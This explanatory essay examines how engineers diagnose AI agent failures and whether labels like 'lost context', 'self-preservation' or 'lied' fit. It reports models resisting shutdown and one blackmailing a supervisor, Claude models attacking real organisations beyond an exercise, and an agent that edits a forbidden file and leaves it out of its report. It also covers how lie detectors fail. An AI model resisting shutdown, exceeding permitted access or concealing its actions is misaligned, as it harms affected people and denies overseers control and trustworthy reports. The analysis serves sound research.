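| AppWorld | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| ALFWorld | 8 | 20 | 2 |

In one "incomplete" case, a user asked the agent to delete a payment card from several apps. The agent deleted it from one and never checked whether the others had it.

In the ALFWorld runs, the label "overlooked" could cover several different causes, because a script assigned it by looking for fixed phrases in the log. If the task required cooling an object and the agent picked it up but never cooled it, the script counted the requirement as overlooked. But the agent may have misunderstood the requirement, or spent its remaining steps looking for the fridge. For AppWorld, Claude Opus 4.6 read the runs and chose the main root cause, so those counts depend on a model's judgement. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents overlook information when it is many steps back or buried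 in a long tool result. This is plausible, but it is their interpretation of the labelled runs, not the result of an experiment.

They also added a second agent to prevent these failures. Before every action that would change something, it brings back relevant facts from the run and looks up missing ones. On the harder AppWorld tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0% to 62.6%. Because the second agent addresses both kinds of failure, we can't tell from the gain how common each one was. Collecting more information didn't help on its own. On the ordinary tasks, asking the agent to explore before it started lowered its success rate from 63.7% to 61.9%, while asking it to inspect content before acting raised the rate to 69.6%.

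*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Its label "insufficient context" applies when the model's input lacks essential information, "context miss" when the agent overlooks something in its history, and "instruction unfollowing" when it departs from its instructions. A full log can confirm or rule out insufficient context. But if the restriction was in the input, the billing.py edit fits both "context miss" and "instruction unfollowing".

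Information can also go missing when an agent uses an external memory, where software searches records of past sessions and adds what it finds to the model's input. *MemTrace* (2026) examined 300 questions that depended on such records. The search failed to find the right session for only 21 (7.0%). For another 220 (73.3%), it found the session but the system still answered wrongly. Finding the session doesn't guarantee that the software passed the relevant sentence to the model, so an annotator who concluded that the model overlooked the evidence in those 220 cases could be wrong. The engineer would again have to check the model's input.

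### Summaries of long histories

When a run grows too long, a harness may replace the early turns with a summary. If the run grows too long again, a model summarises that summary together with the newer turns. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how this repeated summarising affects an agent's behaviour, with MiniMax-M3 as both the agent and the summariser.

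The experiments used AppWorld, where an agent can look up most facts again if it loses them. Summaries were no better than dropping the oldest turns, except under the tightest limit on context length, where the agent completed 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% without them. Both methods did worse than keeping the full history.

The summaries also made the agent less likely to stop when it had finished. At the last decision in each run, Min and colleagues sampled ten possible next actions for each version of the history. Under a limit of about 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the run in 44.6% of samples with a summary, compared with 77.2% when the harness had dropped the oldest turns and 66.6% with the full history.

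Another experiment measured how much influence recent turns keep after a model summarises them. The researchers sampled 24 next actions for each version of the history and compared their distribution with that from the full history. A distance of 0 means the two distributions are the same. Keeping the recent turns word for word after an older summary gave a distance of 0.149. Including them in the summary gave 0.233, and leaving them out gave 0.289. Summarising the recent turns therefore avoided 0.056 of the 0.140 increase caused by leaving them out, so by this measure the summary preserved 40% of their influence.

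Finally, they restarted runs at 590 points where the harness had made a summary, with and without the new summary. With the summary, the agent's first action failed or was blocked more often, by about 0.108 actions per restart, and the agent soon began repeating earlier calls more often. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the restarts relied on rerunning the recorded actions, and nobody measured whether this restored the same state. Random mismatches in state seem unlikely to explain a difference that persists across so many restarts, but they make its size less certain.

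Min and colleagues list several ways a summary can do this damage, including omitting information, distorting progress, and retaining information that the agent fails to use. They acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate these. For a single instruction, reading the summary is often enough to tell which one occurred. Suppose the summary of the billing.py run turned "don't touch billing.py" into "avoid restructuring billing.py". The agent then followed the instruction it received, and the misreading happened when a model wrote the summary. "Misread intent" would be an accurate label for the run, but an engineer who changed the agent's prompt to fix it would be changing the wrong part of the system.

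*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that most summaries created only a little extra work for the agent, while a few caused most of the severe damage. An average over many summaries is therefore a poor guide to one failed run, and the engineer should read the summaries that came before the edit.

### Finding an instruction in a long input

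Even if the restriction was in the input at turn forty, the model may have failed to retrieve it. Models retrieve earlier text through attention heads, some of which specialise in copying. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) located these copying heads by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text, such as a recommendation to eat a sandwich in a San Francisco park, and asking a question that only this sentence answered.

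As the model writes each token of the answer, a head counts as copying that token if it pays most attention to the same token in the hidden sentence. If k is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and g is the set that the head copies, then

retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

An attention head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. In each model Wu and colleagues studied, only about 3% to 6% of the heads averaged more than 0.1. When they switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model's score on the test fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off randomly chosen heads had a much smaller effect.

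The heads also behaved differently in different kinds of failure. When a model invented an answer, the heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which carries little information. When it gave half the answer, they had missed part of the hidden sentence. When it quoted an irrelevant passage, they were active but attended to the wrong part of the input. An annotator could reasonably label all three failures "lost context".

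The retrieval score measures copying rather than obeying, so it may miss heads that matter for following instructions. The heads it finds may also depend on shared words. *HeadMem* (2026) selected heads by a related method and found that they match words in the question to the same words in the context, and miss evidence that shares no words with the question. Switching off 16 of these heads lowered Llama's score on 20 long-context tests from 82.5 to 54.4. This suggests that "Don't touch billing.py" should be easier to retrieve than "leave the payments team's code alone", because it contains the name of the file the agent is about to open. An engineer could test this by replaying the run with each wording, after checking that the model knows which code belongs to the payments team.

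Similar heads matter when small models act as agents. In *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026), agents received records of earlier runs in their prompts, which improved their performance. Switching off ten retrieval heads in Qwen 2.5 7B, or five in Llama 3.1 8B, removed much of this benefit, while switching off the same number of random heads made little difference. This shows that the agents used those heads to draw on past runs, but not that a particular failure happened because the heads failed to retrieve the relevant information.

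### Information that the model has but doesn't use

A model can also find the relevant passage and still answer wrongly. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave three small open models a list of 100 pairs of random codes and asked which code was paired with a given one. In a second task, the models had to answer a question using the one relevant document among 30. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict the position of the relevant pair or document from the activations at the last prompt token.

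For the codes, a probe on at least one layer could always identify the position almost perfectly, even when the model answered wrongly or denied that the code was in the list. For the documents, the best probe was also more accurate than the model's own answers. Lu and colleagues call this "know but don't tell". When the relevant document was in the middle of the input, probes could identify its position only in later layers, and the later this happened, the less often the model answered correctly.

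The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which only has to choose among 100 positions, while the model has to reproduce a long random code. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that knowing where a fact is differs from knowing its content. Still, "lost context" would be a misleading label if it implied that the model had kept no information about the right passage.

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested whether a probe could recover the right answer when a model gave a wrong one. The researchers gave 16 models, with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters, lists that paired eight names with eight tasks. After some random text, they asked which task belonged to one of the names. Fourteen models made enough mistakes to measure. On those mistakes, the probe identified the right task about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight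 tasks at random. When the researchers kept the list the same and asked about a different name, the probe's answer usually changed to match, so it was not just detecting which words were present.

The models therefore retained usable information about some of the answers they got wrong, though the probe missed about two-thirds of them. The researchers then pushed the activations towards the task the probe had picked, without supplying the right answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. This is better evidence of unused information than the probe results alone, although the push also turned some right answers into wrong ones. Ravulapalli and colleagues emphasise that the average does not identify which individual failures involved unused information. A researcher would need to test a specific run to support a label on its transcript.

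### When an older instruction wins

Users often change their minds during a run, and an agent may then follow the old version of an instruction. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied this by repeatedly giving the same variable a new value and then asking for the current one. Of Qwen 2.5 7B's 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of the right variable. Input length alone did not explain the errors. GPT-4o and several models with around 70 billion parameters also made mistakes after 64 changes, but answered every question correctly in equally long inputs without changes.

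When the models gave an old value, the current one was usually still readable from their activations. A probe choosing among 21 values gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama. With shuffled labels, that average was between 3.2% and 6.4%.

The models seemed to have trouble selecting the right value. Guo and colleagues measured how much of the attention paid to any of the variable's values went to old ones:

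old-value share = A(old) / (A(old) + A(current))

After adjustment for length, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher in Qwen's wrong answers than in its right ones. Old values can together receive more attention than the current value, even when the current value has the highest score. In one attention head, each position's share of attention is proportional to e raised to its score. If the current value scores one point higher than each of five old values, it receives e / (e + 5), or 35% of the attention, and the old values together receive 65%. If the head copies a value with a probability equal to its share of attention, it will usually copy an outdated one.

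Interventions support this account. A head scores each earlier position by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from the earlier one. Guo and colleagues built a successful counterpart for each of 120 failed prompts by renaming the earlier assignments so that they no longer competed. Copying the old values' keys from the successful run into the failed one closed 49.2% of the gap between the two runs' answer scores, while copying the current value's key made the error worse. In the much smaller model Pythia-160M, removing the heads that favoured old values corrected 38.4% of the errors, compared with 8.7% for random heads in the same layers.

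Later text can undo an early repair. Correcting the key for the latest update in Pythia-160M eliminated 92.8% of the failures when the question came immediately, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came first. In Qwen, moving a mention of an old value closer to the question raised the rate of old-value errors from 14.8% to 36.7%, even though the mention stated that the value was out of date. GPT-4o made no such errors in either case.

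This matters for the forbidden file because the agent's to-do list may have mentioned optimising billing.py much more recently than the user mentioned leaving it alone. The agent's own notes would then have outweighed the restriction, even though it was still in context and the agent didn't deliberately ignore it. Rewording the to-do item in a replay would test this, though the edit might also stop because the agent no longer planned to make it.

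Newer models make similar errors on harder material. Given logs of 2,048 operations in a warehouse or a software release, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state for only 9 of 40 questions and Claude Opus 4.8 for 18 of 40, although nine of Opus's failures were responses that ran out of space. Both answered all 40 correctly when they received the final state directly. The study examined the internals only of small open models, so the newer models may have the same trouble with attention, or they may have made an error in tracking the state somewhere in the 2,048 steps.

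### What conversations alone can show

Behavioural experiments can establish that a model had the ability and the information to succeed. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and Hayashi compared fully specified requests with conversations that revealed the details gradually. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower in conversation. The models lost some ability and much more reliability, and they tended not to recover after a mistake.

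An annotator who saw only the failed conversations might write "cannot do the task". The single-message results show that this label would often be wrong, but they don't show what caused the failures. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same drop to a communication breakdown between the user and the model. On this account, "misread intent" would be a better label than "lost context".

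In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to a request spread over several messages as they would to the full request in one message. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. This success doesn't settle the dispute either, because the training could have improved their retrieval of earlier details, their guesses about what the user wanted, or both.

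The order of text in a prompt can cause errors for a reason that no transcript would reveal. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) studies models that process text from left to right, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If a multiple-choice question lists its options before the passage they refer to, the model processes the options without access to the passage. When the researchers put the passage first but blocked the options' attention to it, average accuracy across 21 models fell from 69.26% to 42.46%. With the options first, repeating them after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points. An annotator might well have labelled errors caused by the prompt's layout as "ignored the passage".

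Experiments can also show that retrieval is only part of the problem. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) studied models that investigate a scientific question and then fail to draw the right conclusion from their own results. Accuracy was close to 100% when the models were shown decisive evidence, the two competing explanations and the result that each one predicted. It fell to between 51% and 74% when the models had to work out the predictions themselves, and it fell further in live investigations. The models often struggled with what the decisive result implied, so the label "overlooked the evidence" would be misleading if it suggested that they had failed to find that result in the log.

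### Testing for a narrow reading

"Misread intent" claims that the model retrieved the restriction and understood it to allow the edit. A cheap way to test this is to give a fresh copy of the model the user's original message and ask whether it permits adding a small cache to billing.py. Take the earlier priors of 0.5 for A (not retrieved), 0.3 for B (read too narrowly) and 0.2 for C (outweighed by a default). Suppose the model would answer "no" 95% of the time under A or C, but only 30% of the time under B. If it answers "no", the probability of B becomes

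(0.30 × 0.3) / (0.30 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.12

A rises to 0.63 and C to 0.25. The result doesn't rule out B, because a model may read a sentence more carefully when asked about it than when handling a slow web page. The engineer should ask several times and word the question so that it doesn't suggest an answer.

If the model instead answers that a cache is fine, an engineer has good reason to favour B and clarify the instruction. Testing this inside the model would be harder. A researcher would need activations from cases where a model reads a restriction broadly and cases where it reads the same words narrowly, and would have to show that swapping one set of activations for the other changes what the agent does. Without that intervention, a probe might only detect that the model was about to make the edit.

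### Instructions that lose to a default

Researchers can test whether a model falls back on a habit by keeping the input the same and changing the instruction. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gave small models each input twice, once with the usual instruction and once with a clearly defined alternative. If a model still gave the ordinary correct answer when given the alternative, the researchers counted it as having ignored the instruction. This design separates inability to do the ordinary task from failure to follow the alternative instruction. But a model that didn't retrieve the alternative instruction would give the same ordinary answer, so "ignored" describes the output, not how the model treated the instruction.

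In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) found a direction in models' representation of the input that predicted whether the response would follow the instruction. Apple's summary of the work, *Do LLMs Internally “Know” When They Follow Instructions?* (2025), reports that shifting the representation along this direction made models follow instructions more often than random shifts did, without making their responses worse.

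The intervention shows that the direction affects compliance. Saying that the model "knows" is a stronger claim, because a direction that predicts success might reflect how clearly the prompt is worded. The finding also doesn't separate the rival explanations of the billing.py edit, because a shift that makes a model more compliant could help it retrieve the instruction or give the instruction more weight against a habit.

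An engineer can separate those two explanations better by varying how far back the restriction is and how much the forbidden edit would help in replays. The percentages below are invented to show the patterns to look for.

| Replay | Edits if the problem is retrieval | Edits if a default outweighs the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction far back, edit barely useful | 60% | 10% |
| Restriction far back, edit very useful | 60% | 60% |
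| Restriction just before the edit, edit barely useful | 5% | 10% |
| Restriction just before the edit, edit very useful | 5% | 50% |

If the agent fails to retrieve the restriction, violations should depend mostly on how far back the restriction appears in the context. If a default outweighs the restriction, we would expect the agent to break it even when it is recent, provided the default strongly favours the edit. The results may not separate these causes cleanly, since a weakly retrieved instruction could also be easier to outweigh.

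### Errors in the agent's own reasoning

Annotators sometimes write that an agent "could not see the error" when it builds on a mistake in its own reasoning. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Self-Correction Illusion* by inserting a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning. For each setting, they kept 30 tasks in which the model carried on without correcting the statement. They then asked the model to check its work, either with the statement only in its original place or with an identical copy also presented as coming from another source.

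The table shows, for six of the twelve settings, how often the model explicitly identified the statement as wrong. "Memory" means the copy appeared in the system message, marked as coming from memory.

| Model and task | Own reasoning only | User's message | Tool result | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, maths | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
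| Llama 3.3 70B, logic puzzles | 0.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

In ten of the twelve settings, at least one change of source produced a statistically significant improvement, and the largest improvement in each of those ten settings ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. The wording of the claim stayed the same, so inability to recognise the error can't explain most of these failures.

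Chen and colleagues tested on Qwen whether the copy helped simply by drawing attention to the mistake. Repeating the statement inside the model's own reasoning raised the correction rate by only 6.7 points. Putting the statement in brackets or another neutral wrapper raised the rate to 40.0% at most, compared with 70.0% for the memory version. Warning the model that its earlier reasoning might contain errors didn't help.

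The label "failed to correct the error" would also be misleading for many of these runs. When the false statement appeared only in their own reasoning, Qwen and Llama still reached the right final answer in 76.7% and 70.0% of the maths tasks. They often worked out the correct value again without mentioning the false one. Changing the statement's source made them name the mistake much more often, but did not significantly change how often they got the final answer right.

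Chen and colleagues conclude that models have learned to respond to statements from other sources but not to treat a statement in their own reasoning as something they can reject. This fits the results, but they found no internal evidence for it. A probe on Qwen's final-layer activations predicted whether it would correct the error no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The effect is smaller or absent in models that already check their reasoning well. DeepSeek-R1 named the error every time, wherever it appeared, but was tested in only 57 trials. The researchers selected tasks where the models initially missed the error, so the percentages don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

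An engineer could apply the same test to the billing.py run by presenting the agent's to-do item as a suggestion from the user's colleague and asking the agent to check it against the user's instructions. If the agent objects, it was able to recognise the conflict. The test would not explain why it did not object when the item was in its own list.

### Choosing a test

No published study appears to have traced a forgotten or violated instruction through the internals of a deployed commercial agent. The closest evidence comes from small open models, usually on short artificial tasks, and from the experiment that switched off retrieval heads in agents with memory. Engineers investigating a real failure will therefore usually have to rely on the input log and replays. The tests below can narrow down the causes behind each label.

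| Label | Rival causes | Cheapest test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | The harness removed or reworded the instruction; the model did not retrieve it; a more recent mention crowded it out | Read the exact input for the failing turn. If the instruction is there, replay with the competing mentions removed |
| Misread intent | A summary changed the meaning; the model read the instruction narrowly; a default outweighed it | Compare the summary with the original, then ask a fresh copy of the model whether the original permits the action |
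| Ignored instruction | The model did not retrieve the instruction; a default outweighed it | Replay with the instruction near and far, and with the forbidden action more and less useful |
| Overlooked evidence | The evidence never reached the model; the model did not find it; the model could not work out what it implied | Check the input, supply the evidence by itself, then add what each explanation predicts |
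| Could not see the error | The model cannot recognise the error; it does not challenge its own reasoning | Present the same statement as coming from someone else and ask the model to check it |

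## Labels that name a motive: self-preservation and lying

The agent's final report on the billing.py run did not mention that it had edited a forbidden file. An annotator might add the label "concealed the edit". This implies more than "left the edit out of the report" because it gives the agent a motive, which should also affect what it does in other situations. An agent that was hiding the edit would leave it out when the user was likely to object and mention it when the user had allowed it. An engineer could test this by replaying the run without the restriction and checking whether the report mentions the edit. If the agent's reports rarely list the files it changed, whether or not the user had restricted them, it probably wasn't hiding anything.

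"Made an error" can be true of one run even if the agent never makes that error again. A label that names a goal or a belief also implies what the agent would have done in different circumstances. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain the difference with a scale from research on animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player who bluffs is acting on a guess about what the opponent will think, and would play differently against someone who never folds. To find out whether the dog is more like the opossum or the poker player, one could watch what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. One whine isn't enough to tell, and for the same reason a single transcript is rarely enough to support a label that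 names a goal or a belief.

### Models that interfered with a shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models, partway through a set of maths problems, interfered with a shutdown they had been told to allow. Labelling this "self-preservation" implies that the models would also resist shutdown in other settings, including ones where they had no work left to finish.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar set-up. They first read the model's reasoning. When Gemini had been told to allow the shutdown and didn't, it wrote that it needed to finish the problems or at least save its progress. Its reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The researchers suspected that the instructions to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown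 conflicted, and that it was unclear to the model which took priority.

They then made changes to the set-up that should affect a strong survival drive differently from a confusion about priorities. The last column shows how often Gemini complied immediately in 1,000 runs of each version.

| Set-up | Expected from a strong survival drive | Expected from unclear priorities | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
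| The user says in advance to allow the shutdown | Resistance | Some resistance | 84% |
| The user adds that the shutdown takes priority | Resistance | Compliance | 100% |
| The user also says that a newer model will replace this one | More resistance | Compliance | 100% |
| The shutdown comes after the problems are finished | Resistance | Compliance | 100% |

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs each.

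The 84% figure overstates the original problem because the researchers counted any delay as a failure, even if the model only looked around before complying. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the clearer prompt also told the models how to comply as well as what to put first, so it changed two things at once. The last version in the table avoids this problem because it kept the original wording and changed only when the shutdown came.

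The researchers formed their hypothesis by reading the transcripts, then tested it by changing the prompt and the timing. The test didn't require the model's stated reasons to be faithful, because the prediction about its behaviour could have failed whatever the model had written. Although the researchers specialise in model internals, they didn't need to examine any activations.

### What the clearer prompt left open

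*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) is the fullest study of shutdown resistance, written by members of the group that first reported it. It covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly instructed not to.

Clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown much more in some models than in others. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when they weren't told to allow the shutdown. An instruction in the user's message to allow it reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when told that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and in 2% when the user said that the shutdown took priority over any other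 instruction.

The instruction that left Grok 4 at 67% was not very ambiguous, so unclear priorities can't fully explain that model's behaviour. A strong default of finishing the task, like the one suggested for the billing.py edit, would fit better.

Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put general rules, than when it was in the user's message. A wish to survive would not obviously produce this difference, which is easier to explain if the behaviour depends on how a model weighs competing instructions.

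The two teams disagree less than the labels suggest. One of the Palisade researchers has written that a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour, and that the group never attributed it to a general wish to survive. The DeepMind test is therefore evidence against an interpretation of Palisade's experiment that Palisade's team did not hold. The teams do disagree about how reliably a clear instruction removes the behaviour. In DeepMind's set-up, Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than DeepMind's own.

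Critics of the DeepMind test object that removing a behaviour with an instruction doesn't show why it occurred. A model could have some reason to avoid being shut down and still obey a firm order. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference for staying on could remain, but argue that this environment is too sensitive to wording to measure it. Their version in which the shutdown comes after the task partly answers the objection, because it removed the conflict between the two without adding a stronger order. A drive strong enough to explain the original resistance should have had some effect there too.

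Part of the dispute is about what "self-preservation" means, so both sides can accept the same results and still disagree about whether the label fits. A model can't finish a task after it has been shut down, so a capable model with almost any goal has a reason to stay on. Critics find this worrying whether or not the model cares about its own survival, because the same reasoning could lead to other unwanted behaviour that nobody has thought to forbid. Defenders of the test reply that the source of the goal matters. If the user supplied the goal, the user can also limit it, whereas an instruction might not override a goal that the model brings to every task.

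Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied only one kind of task, and that the results for the twelve models other than Grok 4 might even count as evidence against widespread resistance. But unfinished work can't explain every reported case. Thorstad also describes a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Most of the models in that research still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the emails said that the replacement would have the same priorities. The researchers could not tell how much of this came from a wish to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the scenario.

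### When a false statement is a lie

Suppose the user asks the agent whether it changed billing.py, and it answers "no", but the file history shows that it did. The user would see the same answer whether the agent was mistaken or lying. If a summary had replaced the turn containing the edit, the answer may have been an honest mistake. If the edit was still in the agent's input and the agent retrieved it, "lied" is a serious possibility.

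*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. The label "deceived the user" can require more. Smith and colleagues focus mainly on strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. An annotator who uses the label in that sense is making claims about the model's beliefs, its goal and how it expects the user to react.

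Anyone building a lie detector needs examples with reliable labels to test it, and Smith and colleagues argue that there aren't yet enough of them. Researchers usually establish what a model believes by asking it a question in a neutral setting, then count a different answer in another setting as a lie. But the second setting may have made the model play a part, or changed what it believes.

In one benchmark scenario, the model is a secret agent guarding documents, and the prompt mentions an incident that nobody else knows about. When the president asks whether everything is secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro says yes, and the benchmark would count this as dishonest. But Gemini also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to write prompts like the benchmark's, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If Gemini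 treated the exchange as fiction, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

Gemma 3 27B gave wrong answers to questions from users who said that the right answer would help them do serious harm. The prompt allowed only a single letter, so the model could not refuse in the ordinary way. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it may have been looking for a compromise between refusing and following the format, because a model that wanted to deceive the user would be unlikely to explain what it was doing. They acknowledge that it may instead have wanted to deceive the user and failed to suppress the explanation.

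A prompt may also change a model's beliefs. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, getting Gemini to say otherwise was very hard. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Gemini's claim to be Qwen was false, but Gemini wasn't lying if the first prompt had changed what it believed about itself.

Researchers who look for statements the model believes are false, rather than for deception, don't have to establish the model's goal, but they still have to establish what it believes. They can also look for an admission in the model's written reasoning, but a detector they test only on admitted lies might miss all the others.

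### Building models that lie

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to create more reliable examples of lying. They first examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to give a false answer might have come to believe it, or might give it automatically.

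They then trained 13 models of their own. Some acted on a belief that the user was a woman, but denied having any information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only the test responses in which the model's reasoning clearly expressed the hidden belief. The reasoning alone was not enough to show that a model held the belief, because they had trained the models on written reasoning, which the models might have been imitating.

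They therefore gave the models new tasks where the belief would matter without anyone mentioning it. One was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the spelling of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.5 used the intended gender in 60% of such tests and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. An earlier model that other researchers had trained to treat the user as female still assumed a man 23% of the time. The new models' belief affected more than their answers to direct questions, which is the kind of evidence needed to justify a label that names a belief.

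The researchers tested three detectors that use activations or output scores, on lies that a prompt had asked for and on the trained models. Balanced accuracy averages a detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained models | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
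| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first probe's accuracy was almost at chance, but its AUROC was well above 0.50, so it tended to give lies higher scores than honest answers. Much of its failure came from a badly placed cut-off, as with the small logic model that answered YES to everything. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how an earlier study of this kind of probe had set its cut-off. Correcting the error lowered the share of lies detected from at least 96% to 73.2%, at a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

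The second probe worked well, with an accuracy of 0.85, when a prompt told an ordinary model to keep the secret about the user's gender, so its lower score on the trained models probably comes from the training rather than the kind of secret. The other two detectors did badly on this secret even when it came from a prompt.

A fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, reached 0.82 on the trained models. But it had an advantage, because the researchers had selected the examples by looking for the belief in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is partly circular, since they have to detect a model's belief to show that it differs from what the model says. They can therefore build test cases only from lies that are already detectable somewhere. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but that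 these detectors may be useful alongside other evidence.

### What Claude Mythos 5 believed

Anthropic had to revise a label of this kind. In July 2026, it disclosed that three Claude models had attacked real organisations during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

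Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) largely accepted this reasoning as stated. It said that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. About six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the claim about belief, saying the company should not have based it only on what Claude said it believed. The assessment described the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness.

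Much of the evidence for the change came from rerunning the model. The researchers added signs that the internet was real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. This raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the internet was or might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went beyond the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had gone beyond the exercise only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, doubts about that belief should have made it do so less often.

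The belief may still have mattered. When the researchers added a line stating that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued by the same route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. "Reckless" describes Mythos 5 fairly well here, since it seems to have been willing to act when it might be causing real harm, but much less willing when it had been told that it was.

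The evidence for biased reasoning is harder to interpret. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result from the run in isolation, they judged that 79% probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the copies were asked directly whether each result was real. The original model had been told that it had no internet access, and had some reason to doubt signs that it did.

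Anthropic found no evidence in the model's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of being misleading, so "lied about the simulation" would be too strong. When the researchers paused the run and asked about real-world harm, the model admitted the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they described the question as a private note. It also contradicted itself under further questioning, and Anthropic concludes that at least one of those answers can't have been an honest report of its beliefs. Alternatively, the model may have had no stable belief to report and formed a new judgement each time it was asked.

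The researchers also used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated during 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The descriptions can contain false details, and some that seemed to reveal a hidden motive may only have summarised the text. For example, "building a justification for continuing" could describe an argument for continuing that the model was writing. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own, though they made the company slightly more doubtful that the model believed its environment was simulated. The reruns are better evidence for the new labels.

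Similar tests led to a different conclusion about Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company after recognising that it was real. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model engaged the company's systems, from 69% of runs to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a firm message from the user reduced it to zero. The best explanation is that Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission. The label "mistook reality for a simulation" would therefore be wrong for Opus 4.7's attack and only partly right for Mythos 5's.

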